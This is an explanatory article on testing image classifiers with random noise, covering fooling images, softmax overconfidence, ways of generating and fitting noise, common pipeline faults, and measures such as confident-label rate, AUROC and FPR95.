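# Testing image classifiers on noise: fooling images, rubbish inputs and confident predictions

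## Rubbish inputs, fooling images and what the test asks

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. People usually judge it by its accuracy on new pictures of those classes. A noise test checks its output when the picture shows none of them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave 10,000 images of random static to a neural network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The network nearly always put most of the probability on a single digit, although ten roughly equal probabilities would have been a sensible output. Of these wrong answers, 45.3% were "5", the most common choice, and the average confidence across all of them was 92.8%.

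### From pixels to a confidence

A neural network classifier computes one raw score for each class from the pixel values. These scores are the logits, and a digit reader has ten of them. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. For class $i$ with logit $z_i$,

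$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence.

Softmax came into neural networks around 1990. In *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, Bridle wanted output layers that gave mathematically correct probability distributions. Denker and leCun explained the practical need in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*. A character reader has to combine its best guess with context and with how serious an error would be, so its outputs should be positive and sum to one, like the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes.

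Requiring probabilities to sum to one makes sense when exactly one of the listed outcomes is true. None is true for an image of static, but a softmax over ten digits still divides all the probability among them, and it can represent doubt only by spreading that probability thinly.

The softmax formula creates a further difficulty. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 100 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose an image produces a logit of −1 for "5" and −5 for each of the other nine digits. Softmax gives "5" a probability of 86%, even though ten negative scores could be read as weak evidence for every digit.

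Denker and Burges ran into this problem while building a reader for handwritten ZIP codes (*Image Segmentation and Recognition*, 1992). Their system cut the image into candidate pieces and passed each piece to a network that read single digits. Some of the cuts were bad. In one example, a fragment made a poor "5", and most people would have cut the image elsewhere. But *if* the fragment was a digit at all, it was almost certainly a "5", and softmax supplies that conditional probability. The calculation discarded the information about whether the fragment was a digit, and a noise test checks for that missing information.

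A classifier can still respond well to static by producing ten equal logits, which give each class a probability of 10%. Whether static produces nearly equal logits depends on the network and the static, so one has to measure it.

### Rubbish inputs, fooling images and adversarial examples

A rubbish input is one that a person would assign to none of the classes the classifier was trained on. The definition depends on the list of classes, so a photograph of a truck is rubbish to a digit classifier but a normal input to a vehicle classifier. A fooling image is a rubbish input that a classifier confidently assigns to a real class. The term comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). The fooling images in that paper came from deliberate search, but a sample of static that happens to get a confident label is also a fooling image.

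Both terms are narrower than "out-of-distribution input", which covers anything drawn from a different source than the training data. An experiment by Vasconcelos (1995), in *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, shows the difference. He trained networks on handwritten digits from British envelopes and then presented 7,800 handwritten letters, all of them out-of-distribution. Most letters are rubbish inputs for a digit classifier, but the letter "O" arguably is not, because a person asked to read one as a digit would call it a zero. At one setting of the rejection rule, a network accepted 288 of the 300 "O"s as zeros, and Vasconcelos pointed out that nobody could tell the two apart without context. Noise is an extreme kind of out-of-distribution input, and it is useful for testing because people rarely dispute that it belongs to none of the classes.

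Adversarial examples differ from rubbish inputs and fooling images, although the same papers often discuss both. To make an adversarial example, someone takes a real picture that the classifier labels correctly and alters the pixels very slightly, in a direction chosen to increase the classifier's error the most, so that the label changes. Nguyen and colleagues mention earlier work in which an imperceptible change to a picture switched a network's label from "lion" to "library". Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label a picture received from GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, by altering each pixel by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

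An adversarial example has a right answer that the classifier no longer gives, whereas a fooling image has no right answer among the classes, so any confident label is a mistake. A test with adversarial examples has to limit how far the pixel values may move, because a large enough change could turn a "3" into a genuine "8". A test with fooling images doesn't need this limit, but the tester has to check that the altered image is still rubbish and has not begun to look like the class in question. Adversarial noise, which is noise altered within a fixed distance to raise the classifier's confidence, combines the distance limit of an adversarial example with a rubbish starting point.

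### What counts as an acceptable response

How a classifier should respond to rubbish inputs depends on its output layer. Goodfellow and colleagues describe three arrangements. The table gives the acceptable response for each and works through the earlier example of one logit at −1 and nine at −5.

| Output layer | Acceptable response to rubbish | Result for one logit at −1 and nine at −5 |
|---|---|---|
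| Softmax over ten real classes | Near-uniform probabilities, about 10% each | 86% for one digit |
| Ten independent yes/no outputs | Every output near zero | 27% for one digit, under 1% for each of the others |
| Softmax with an extra rubbish class, its logit fixed at 0 | Most of the probability on the rubbish class | 70% rubbish, 26% for one digit |

The independent outputs do better here because each one passes through its own logistic sigmoid and they don't have to sum to one, so all ten can be low together. The rubbish class works by adding a constant to the softmax sum. Lowering all the real logits together then changes the result, because they fall relative to that constant. Denker and Burges added such a "junk" output to their ZIP code reader because an image might not contain a ZIP code. They held it at −0.8, on a scale where the ordinary outputs normally ran from −1 to +1, and remarked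 that the other outputs could now be high or low with respect to something.

The arithmetic makes the second and third rows look slightly better than they should, because a network trained with a different output layer would produce different logits. Changing the output layer also doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Goodfellow and colleagues replaced softmax with independent outputs, the network still gave confident labels to most of the static.

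The standard for an acceptable response is also stricter than the usual way of counting failures. Goodfellow and colleagues counted an error when any class received a probability above 0.5. A ten-class softmax output that assigns 45% to "5" would not count as an error, though it is far from uniform. A low error rate therefore means that confident labels are rare, but the probabilities may still be far from flat.

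### From digit readers to fooling images

The problem is older than current networks. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, worked out how to run a network in reverse by choosing an output and adjusting the input step by step until the network produces something close to it. They proposed the method partly to test reliability. Vasconcelos, whose thesis reviews this early work, credits them with pointing out that the multilayer perceptron, the standard network of the time, could classify random patterns as confidently as the best genuine examples.

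He also credits them with the first remedy, which was to mix random patterns into the training data and teach the network to reject them. The network can have an extra output for rejected patterns, or all its existing outputs can be trained to stay low when a random pattern appears. Smieja and Mühlenbein proposed the idea again in 1992, and Bromley and Denker (1993) then used it for reading digits in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*. Vasconcelos had reservations because the method depends on the random patterns being representative of everything the network should reject, and in practice one seldom knows what that will be.

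Researchers returned to the subject in December 2014, when networks were approaching human accuracy on photographs. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images that no person could recognise but that leading networks labelled with almost complete certainty. The same month, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such elaborate methods were mostly unnecessary. They thought confident errors on rubbish inputs were easy to find and not mainly a problem of deep networks, and they proposed producing them with much less effort by using Gaussian noise, static whose pixel values are drawn from a bell curve.

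### Why run the test

Smieja and Mühlenbein illustrated the problem with an everyday example, which Vasconcelos retells as the "dog-paw test". A system reads digits that people write on a drawing board. Someone leaves it unattended, and a dog puts its paw on the board. The system should reject the paw print, but neither ordinary training nor ordinary accuracy figures guarantee that it will. Vasconcelos's more serious example is a network that monitors sensors in an industrial plant. The most important readings are the ones unlike anything in the training data, and if the network confidently classified them as normal, it would suppress the alarm.

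The harm a confident error does depends on how the classifier's output is used. Denker and Burges describe a postal customer who pays $1 for each percent of the mail read correctly, charges $10 for each percent read wrongly, and neither pays nor charges for rejected items. If the probabilities can be trusted, these terms make it worth accepting any reading with a confidence above 10/11, or about 91%. The MNIST network's wrong answers on static had an average confidence of 92.8%, which is above even this cautious threshold. Raising the threshold helps only if confidence is lower on rubbish than on real digits.

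Another, more practical reason for using the test is that it takes little work. The tester doesn't need new photographs or anyone to label them. Once the tester has established that the noise belongs to no class, every confident label is an error, and a program can count the errors.

### Three grades of test

Some noise tests are much harder to pass than others, so a reported score means little unless you know which kind of test produced it.

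The easiest of the three tests to pass uses plain noise. The tester draws images at random, without reference to the classifier, and counts the confident labels to estimate how often the classifier errs on that particular noise. This test is the closest of the three to the dog's paw because nobody is trying to produce an error.

The next test uses a gradient to alter the noise. For any image, the gradient of a class's probability shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise that probability fastest. The tester starts from a sample of noise, chooses a class and takes a step in that direction. This requires access to the inside of the network. Unlike a test on plain noise, it measures whether a random image lies close to one that the classifier would confidently call, say, an airplane. Goodfellow and colleagues have direct evidence that this test is harder, because they trained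 a network until it made no errors on plain Gaussian noise and a single gradient step still produced images that fooled it.

The most demanding test is a long search. The tester starts with noise or a plain pattern, makes many small changes and keeps those that raise the confidence, perhaps over thousands of rounds. Nguyen and colleagues did this with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the classifier's outputs. When they retrained MNIST networks to recognise the resulting images as fooling images, a fresh search found new ones, and this continued through many rounds of retraining. A long search tests whether a determined person can find fooling images for a class. Success shows that they can, but failure is weaker evidence that they can't, because the search method may have been poor. For classifiers trained on photographs, Nguyen and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel search failed for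 many classes where a search over regular patterns succeeded.

Goodfellow and colleagues called the evolutionary search overkill, though they allowed that it might be needed for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes. They are right about MNIST if the goal is to find *any* confident error, since static alone is enough. The long search is worth running when a classifier already passes the quicker tests, or when the concern is someone deliberately sending in crafted images. The grades also differ partly in effort. Following a gradient for thousands of steps is a long search, so anyone who reports that the noise was "optimised" should also give the number of steps and attempts.

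## Choosing the noise and fitting a Gaussian to the training data

Tests that give a classifier "Gaussian noise" can differ widely, because the term doesn't specify the noise's brightness, its contrast or whether neighbouring pixels vary together. Any of these can change the classifier's response. A Gaussian distribution over images has a mean, which is an image, and a covariance, which is a table of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. The main methods for generating noise differ in how much of the mean and covariance they take from the training images.

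### From standard noise to one Gaussian per class

To make standard Gaussian noise, the tester draws every pixel independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, without using the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used this noise to test classifiers trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes.

Noise matches the training data slightly more closely when it is drawn using one mean and one variance for all pixels. On a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink), MNIST pixels have an overall mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081. Noise with these two values has about the same brightness and contrast as a digit image, but ink is as likely to appear in a corner as in the middle.

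Giving each pixel its own mean and variance corrects this. On MNIST, the border then stays blank and the noise is concentrated in the centre. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant that draws each pixel at random from the values that pixel takes in the training images. This reproduces each pixel's whole distribution and never produces an impossible value, but the pixels are still independent of one another.

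The full fitted Gaussian also includes the covariance between pixels. Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to have similar values, so noise sampled from this Gaussian forms soft patches instead of grain.

Fitting a separate Gaussian to each class matches the training data most closely, but on simple images the samples can look like real members of the class. Belrose and colleagues generated images that matched each class's mean and covariance and kept the pixels within their valid range. The MNIST samples were clearly recognisable digits. Samples for SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street, were harder to read, and the CIFAR-10 samples looked nothing like their classes. A classifier that confidently reads a class-wise MNIST sample as a "3" may be right, so this method is unsuitable for a noise test on MNIST.

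### Uniform, shuffled and blurred noise

Uniform noise gives every value in a range the same chance. It is easy to keep within the valid pixel range, but its contrast depends on the range chosen. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, used two versions on CIFAR-10, one with pixels drawn between 0 and 1 and another with pixels drawn between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrower range gives an almost flat grey image with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

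Shuffled noise is a training image with its pixels moved to random positions, so it keeps exactly the same pixel values. A shuffled digit is a black square with scattered white specks, which matches MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels better than any Gaussian does.

Both kinds of noise are grainy, whereas photographs are mostly smooth. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, therefore blurred their noise, half of which was uniform and half shuffled training images. They smoothed each image with a Gaussian filter 1.0 to 2.5 pixels wide, then rescaled its values to fill the range from 0 to 1 again. Blurring averages many independent pixels, and at a width of 2.5 it cuts the standard deviation of uniform noise from 0.29 to about 0.03, so without rescaling the images would be nearly plain grey. Hein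 and colleagues also used this noise in training.

### How far standard noise lies from the digits

The length of an image is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. In standard Gaussian noise each squared pixel averages 1, so the squares add up to about 784 and the length is about 28. It hardly varies, and nearly all samples fall between 26 and 30. For a digit, the average squared pixel is the squared mean plus the variance:

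$$0.1307^2 + 0.3081^2 \approx 0.112, \qquad \sqrt{784 \times 0.112} \approx 9.4.$$

A sample of standard noise is about three times as long as a typical digit. It is also far from all the digits, typically about 29.5 away, while two randomly chosen digits are typically no more than about 12 apart.

| Noise on MNIST | What it takes from the digits | Typical length | Pixels outside 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
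| Standard Gaussian | Nothing | 28 | 66% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | The valid range | 16 | None |
| Gaussian, one mean and variance | Overall brightness and contrast | 9.4 | 34% |
| Shuffled digits | The exact pixel values | 9.4 | None |
| Gaussian, full mean and covariance | Each pixel's mean and variance, and how pixels vary together | 9.4 | Some |

Half the pixels in standard noise are below 0 and another 16% are above 1, so about two thirds fall outside the valid range. No scanner could produce such an image, because a pixel can't have a negative amount of ink.

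A confident label on this noise has two possible causes. The network may fail to detect that the image contains no digit, or the extreme pixel values may have produced large differences between its logits. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that linear models give more extreme predictions farther from the training data, so the second cause is plausible. To separate the two, the tester can repeat the test with noise from the third row of the table, which has just as little content but the same length as a digit image. If most of the confident labels disappear, they were due to the original noise's distance from the training data.

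### Fitting the covariance and drawing samples

For the full fit, the tester unrolls each training image into a column of $d$ numbers, 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. With $n$ training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the estimates are

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat\mu)(x_i-\hat\mu)^\top.$$

The raw covariance usually needs a small correction. When there are few images for the number of pixels, the estimate exaggerates the largest variances and understates the smallest. MNIST has a further problem: some border pixels are blank in every training image, so their variance is exactly zero and the next step of the calculation can fail. Shrinkage deals with both by mixing in a little independent noise of average variance:

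$$\Sigma = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{d}\,I.$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma$ is the sum of all the pixel variances and $I$ is the identity matrix. The mixture leaves the total variance unchanged, so the noise vectors keep the same typical length. Belrose and colleagues fitted each class separately, with only one to three times as many images as dimensions, and chose the amount of shrinkage with a published formula for the best value. A single fit to all 60,000 MNIST images needs much less shrinkage. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a border pixel that was always blank gets a standard deviation one tenth of the root-mean-square value across pixels, which shows as a faint speckle.

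The Cholesky factorisation, a standard routine in numerical software, then finds a lower-triangular matrix $L$ with $LL^\top = \Sigma$. To draw an image, the tester fills a vector $z$ with $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers and computes

$$x = \hat\mu + Lz.$$

This works because $z$ has covariance $I$, so $Lz$ has covariance $L I L^\top = \Sigma$. The tester computes $L$ once, and each sample then requires one matrix multiplication. As a quick check, the tester can draw about 10,000 samples and compare their average image and average squared length with those of the training set.

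### Photographs of ImageNet size

The covariance matrix has $d^2$ entries, and the computation needed to factorise it grows with $d^3$. For this reason, Belrose and colleagues mainly used images of 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels. In early experiments with high-resolution images, their numerical software crashed on the very large matrices. For 64 × 64 colour images, the matrix has 150 million entries. ImageNet classifiers commonly take images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, so the matrix has nearly 23 billion entries and fills about 90 gigabytes in single precision.

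One way round this is to fit the Gaussians to smaller images. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, needed class-wise Gaussians at this size as starting points for image synthesis. They shrank the photographs by a factor of four in each direction, which made the covariance matrix 256 times smaller, then fitted the Gaussians and enlarged the samples by repeating each pixel. However, the resulting noise consists of flat 4 × 4 blocks, so it has no finer detail and has hard edges that photographs lack.

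A low-rank fit keeps the full resolution but describes the variation with a limited number of patterns. The simplest version never computes a covariance at all. The tester takes $m$ training images, draws one standard Gaussian number $z_i$ for each and forms

$$x = \hat\mu + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m-1}}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,(x_i-\hat\mu),$$

with $\hat\mu$ now the mean of those $m$ images. The result has exactly the mean and covariance of the $m$ images. With a handful of images the samples are visible blends of photographs. With many thousands they are proper noise, and using the entire training set gives the full fitted Gaussian (without shrinkage). A program can build a thousand samples at once by keeping a thousand running sums during one pass through the data.

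A frequency-domain fit is even more compact, but it assumes that pixels vary together in the same way everywhere in the image. The tester subtracts the mean image from each training image, takes the Fourier transform, which splits the result into waves from coarse to fine, and averages the squared strength of each wave across the training set. The tester then reweights independent noise to have those average strengths and transforms it back. The result looks like soft clouds, because photographs vary mostly at coarse scales. Colour images need a 3 × 3 covariance matrix at each frequency to keep the red, green and blue channels related. The method suits photographs fairly well but suits MNIST badly, because the digits sit in the middle of a blank frame, which violates the assumption.

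### Why a fitted Gaussian is a different test

The simplest classifiers compute linear scores. A linear score multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, $s = w^\top x + b$. Over any collection of images with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$,

$$\text{mean of } s = w^\top\mu + b, \qquad \text{variance of } s = w^\top\Sigma\,w.$$

The mean and variance of a linear score depend on the images only through $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. A fitted Gaussian has the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as the training data, apart from any shrinkage, so every linear score has the same mean and variance on the noise as on the training images. On standard Gaussian noise, the variance is $w^\top w$. For weights in a random direction on MNIST, the score's standard deviation is then at least three times what it is on digits.

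After fitting, the noise and the real images can differ only in the shape of their distributions. Let $s$ be the difference between the logits of two equally common classes. Suppose $s$ has a bell-shaped distribution centred at +4 for images of one class and at −4 for images of the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Over both classes, $s$ has mean 0 and variance $4^2 + 1^2 = 17$, so its standard deviation is about 4.1. On fitted-Gaussian noise, $s$ follows a single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. Softmax gives one class more than 90% when $s$ is above 2.2 or below −2.2, since $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$.

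| Confidence above | Real images | Fitted-Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 59% |
| 99% | 28% | 27% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 9% |

At the 90% threshold, the noise gets fewer confident labels because its scores are most common near zero, where real images almost never fall. But its bell curve spreads farther out than the two clusters of real scores, so raising the threshold removes real images faster than noise. At 99.9%, most of the remaining confident labels would belong to noise if noise and real images were equally common. A linear classifier with these scores can't avoid this, because it can only reduce the spread of its scores on the noise by reducing it on the training images too. Using one Gaussian per class would restore the two clusters and bring the share of noise labeled confidently at the 90% threshold back to 96%.

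Deep networks aren't linear, and how well the calculation describes them depends on the network. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022) compares fully connected networks, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, with a statistical model trained only on a Gaussian approximation of CIFAR-10. The networks reached 34.8% accuracy and the Gaussian-based model reached 37.6%, which suggests that such networks mostly use the mean and covariance of their inputs.

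Stronger image classifiers learn to use more than these statistics. Belrose and colleagues trained modern convolutional networks and transformers on real photographs and tested them throughout training on samples matched to the statistics of each class. Accuracy on the matched samples rose early in training and later fell, often to below chance, though on MNIST it fell very little. They measured accuracy, not confidence, so the result doesn't show what a noise test would find. But it does mean that the linear figures are a baseline for comparison with a fully trained photograph classifier, not a prediction of its results.

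### The whitened CIFAR-10 images of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues describe their noise for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 as standard Gaussian, but the two networks expected different inputs. The MNIST network took plain pixel values from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a footnote refers to the preprocessing code of an earlier project on maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. In that project, Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013, *Maxout Networks*) normalised the contrast of each image and then applied ZCA whitening.

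Whitening removes the correlations between pixels and evens out the variance in all directions. To do this, the program writes the covariance as $\Sigma = U\Lambda U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the independent patterns of variation and $\Lambda$ holds their variances. It then multiplies each centred image by

$$W = U(\Lambda + \epsilon I)^{-1/2}U^\top.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the calculation stable. *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) notes that it also acts as a low-pass filter, dampening fine patterns that have very little variance. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) reports $\epsilon = 0.1$ for CIFAR-10.

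Running the transformation backwards shows what standard noise at the network's input means in terms of pixels. If $z$ has covariance $I$, then $W^{-1}z$ has covariance

$$W^{-1}W^{-1} = U(\Lambda+\epsilon I)U^\top = \Sigma + \epsilon I.$$

That is a Gaussian fitted to the contrast-normalised photographs, with a little independent noise added. The paper's description suggests that the noise went straight into the network. If so, the CIFAR-10 experiment was close to a fitted-Gaussian test, while the MNIST experiment used noise far outside the data.

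The noise matches the preprocessed images only approximately. The footnote gives the images a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, whereas complete whitening would give 1. The noise vectors were therefore about twice as long as a typical input, with a length of 55 compared with 28. If $\epsilon$ accounts for the gap, the noise's extra length is mostly in the fine detail, which the whitening did not fully amplify.

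### Faults between the noise and the network

Several common mistakes change the noise before it reaches the network. The tester can catch most of them by comparing the mean, standard deviation and range of the first layer's inputs for real images and for noise. It also helps to run real test images through the same code as the noise, because the classifier should reach its usual accuracy on them.

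Many programs normalise images by subtracting the training mean from each pixel and dividing by the training standard deviation. Standard Gaussian noise generated after this step has the brightness and contrast of MNIST when converted back to pixels, and its length of 28 equals that of a normalised digit. If the tester generates the noise before this step, the program divides it by 0.3081, which gives it a length of about 92. Both versions can be described as "standard Gaussian noise on MNIST", but logits several times larger on noise than on digits are a sign of the second. If the tester instead fits noise in pixel units and feeds it without normalisation to a network that expects normalised inputs, the noise has too little contrast. The network also classifies real images less accurately when they are fed in this way.

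Clipping moves every value below 0 up to 0 and every value above 1 down to 1. On MNIST, it halves the length of standard Gaussian noise, from 28 to about 14. It also changes the mean and standard deviation of fitted noise, for example from 0.13 and 0.31 to 0.20 and 0.22. A tester who has to clip should therefore measure the mean and covariance again afterwards. Many pixels at exactly 0 or 1 are a sign that noise has been clipped. Belrose and colleagues avoided the problem in some experiments by searching for samples within the valid range that met the target statistics.

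Rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file is harmless for most noise, since no pixel moves by more than 1/510 of the range. Values outside the range are a bigger problem, because some software wraps them round during conversion. A value slightly below black then becomes almost white, and standard noise turns into uniform noise. The tester would see a flat histogram, and the confident-label rate would differ between the saved images and the same noise in memory.

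**Per-image standardisation.** Some classifiers subtract each image's own mean and divide by its own standard deviation, which cancels the noise level the tester chose. In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) started from noise they describe as N(0, 0.1), without making clear whether 0.1 is the variance or the standard deviation. Their CIFAR-10 pixels ran from 0 to 255, so the image looks black on either reading. But they also applied the tested networks' per-image standardisation, which stretches even noise this faint to full contrast. In a test at several noise levels, a confident-label rate that stays the same at every level is the sign of this fault.

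**Batch normalisation in training mode.** Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals. During training these layers use the mean and variance of the current batch of images, and afterwards they should use fixed values stored from training. If the tester forgets to switch modes, the layers rescale a batch of pure noise by its own mean and variance, which brings its unusual signals closer to the normal range. The network's confidence on an image then depends on the other images in the batch. To detect this, the tester can run one noise image in two different batches and compare the outputs. In many programs, running the network in training mode also updates the stored values, so the noise test may reduce later accuracy on real images.

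## Measuring how often plain noise gets a confident label

Once the noise reaches the classifier undistorted, we can calculate the confident-label rate, which is the share of noise images that the classifier assigns to a real class with a probability above a chosen threshold.

### The count

1. Fix the classifier's weights, the preprocessing and the threshold $t$ before running any noise.
2. Draw $N$ noise images and write down exactly how, including the random seed.
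3. Run the images through the classifier and save every logit.
4. Find each image's confidence, $c(x) = \max_i p_i(x)$, where $i$ runs over the real classes only.
5. Count the images with $c(x) > t$ and divide by $N$.

The rate should appear with the average confidence on the counted images and the share of those images assigned to each class. The average can't fall below the threshold $t$, so an average of 0.6 is low when $t = 0.5$. Saving the logits lets anyone redo the count at another threshold.

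When a classifier has independent yes/no outputs, several of them can exceed the threshold on the same image. The tester counts that image once, so the class shares may add up to more than 100%. Having more classes also gives a noise image more chances to get a confident label. If each of ten outputs independently exceeded the threshold on 5% of noise images, about 40% of the images would get at least one confident label. With a thousand outputs, a rate of 0.1% each would give 63%.

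The softmax sum includes a rubbish class, but the search for the largest probability excludes it. In the earlier example, rubbish got 70% and one digit got 26%, which is not an error at a threshold of 0.5. A program that drops the rubbish output and rescales the rest would put the digit back at 86% and wrongly count an error. A program that takes the largest of all the outputs would also be wrong, because it would count a confident "rubbish" as an error.

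### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues ran this count on several classifiers, using standard Gaussian noise and a threshold of 0.5. The softmax regression in the table is a linear classifier with no hidden layers. An RBF (radial basis function) network scores an image by how close it is to stored reference points, so its scores fall as images get farther from the training data.

| Classifier | Training data | Noise images | Confident-label rate | Average confidence on counted images |
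|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax | MNIST | 10,000 | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, independent outputs | MNIST | 10,000 | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 10,000 | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 10,000 | 0% | Undefined |
| Convolutional maxout network, softmax | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Softmax regression gave a confident label to well over half the noise inputs, so a model doesn't need to be deep to fail this way. But the deep network failed more often and with higher confidence.

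### Which classes the noise lands in

The errors were spread very unevenly across classes. The MNIST maxout network, which favoured "5", gave no confident "8". On CIFAR-10, 49.7% of the errors were "frog", while five of the ten classes (airplane, automobile, horse, ship and truck) got none. The overall rate of 93.4% would have been badly misleading for a system that acts only on "airplane".

The favoured class can differ from one network to another. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, gave a million white-noise images to a small convolutional network that classified MNIST digits with 99.2% accuracy. The network labelled most of them "8", which the 2014 network never chose. On CIFAR-10, *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020) reports that nearly all random noise was labelled "bird", even after retraining from different starting weights and with a different architecture.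 This suggests that the cause is something the networks shared, such as the training photographs or the noise.

With a thousand classes, the skew can be extreme. Borji and Lin also tested ImageNet classifiers on a million images of structured noise, designed to share some patterns with CIFAR-10 photographs. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet each assigned all one million images to a single class, and ResNet-152 assigned none to 564 of the classes. The images were 32 × 32 and the networks were trained at 224 × 224, so the size mismatch may explain part of the result. The counts also include labels at any confidence. Even with these limitations, the results are a good reason to report the largest class's share and the number of empty classes alongside the rate.

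### Choosing the threshold

Under softmax, a class with a probability above 0.5 outweighs all the other classes together. The logit lead needed to reach 0.5 depends on the number of classes. In the earlier ten-class example, a lead of 4 gave a probability of 86%. With a thousand classes, the same lead gives only 5%, because the small terms from the other 999 classes add up in the softmax sum.

A threshold of 0.5 doesn't work with two classes, because the larger probability is always at least 0.5. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a study of two-class models, fully connected networks gave extreme probabilities on out-of-distribution data, while nonparametric Bayesian models stayed around 0.5. Counting the predictions that reach 0.5 would barely distinguish the two kinds of model.

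One alternative is a multiple of chance. Another is entropy, which measures how flat the whole set of probabilities is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The entropy of the predicted probabilities ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally probable. The table shows what each rule requires for a confident label when all classes except the top one share the remaining probability equally.

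| Rule for a confident label | Ten classes | A thousand classes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.5 | 50%, a logit lead of 2.2 | 50%, a lead of 6.9 |
| Confidence above five times chance | 50%, a lead of 2.2 | 0.5%, a lead of 1.6 |
| Entropy below half its maximum | 74%, a lead of 3.2 | 60%, a lead of 7.3 |

A multiple of chance is a poor definition of "confident" when there are many classes, because a label with a probability of 0.5% can meet it, and hardly anyone would act on such a label. The definition does detect outputs that are not uniform, but uniformity is a stricter standard than lack of confidence.

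Two outputs can have the same confidence but different entropy. If a ten-class classifier splits its output evenly between two digits, the confidence is 50% and the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one digit 50% and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the confidence is still 50% but the entropy is 1.79. In practice the difference between the measures may be small. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compared them on a ten-class classifier's real test images and found that they ranked the images almost identically, with a rank correlation that rounds to 1.000. Results on noise could differ, but confidence is simpler and probably enough with ten classes.

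The tester can also set the threshold at the confidence that 95% of real test images exceed. This threshold adjusts automatically to the number of classes and to how confident the classifier usually is. It corresponds to a system that rejects unclear images but must keep most of the good ones. The real images used to set the threshold should be separate from those used to report results. If 1,000 images are used to set it, the true acceptance rate for real images could easily be 94% or 96%.

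This rule can miss very confident errors. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median confidence above 0.99999 on real images. If nearly all real images scored that high, the rule would reject noise labelled with 99% confidence and record no failure.

Confidences this close to 1 also cause a numerical problem. In the 16-bit arithmetic that many systems use, 0.99999 rounds to exactly 1, and more than half of the images would then tie. The tester can avoid this by calculating the log-odds of the leading class $k$ from the logits in higher precision:

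$$\ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = z_k - \ln\sum_{j \neq k} e^{z_j}.$$

The log-odds put images in the same order as confidence does, and they don't bunch up at 1.

For most tests, it makes sense to report the rate at a threshold of 0.5, for comparison with the 2014 figures, and again at the threshold the classifier's users apply. For the postal customer described earlier, that threshold would be 10/11.

### Average confidence and ranking

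Many papers report **mean maximal confidence**, the average of $c(x)$ over all the noise images, instead of a count. The 92.8% in the 2014 table is a different average because it leaves out images at or below the threshold. Those images have confidences between 10% and 50%, so the mean over all the noise images must be between 91% and 92% for the maxout network with softmax, and between 46% and 62% for softmax regression.

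*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) warns that softmax probabilities are misleading on their own, and uses them to rank images instead. Two measures of ranking quality are now standard.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen real image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every real image ranks above all the noise, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, noise gets the higher confidence more often than real images do.

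**The false positive rate at 95% true positives** (FPR95) is the share of noise images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of real images.

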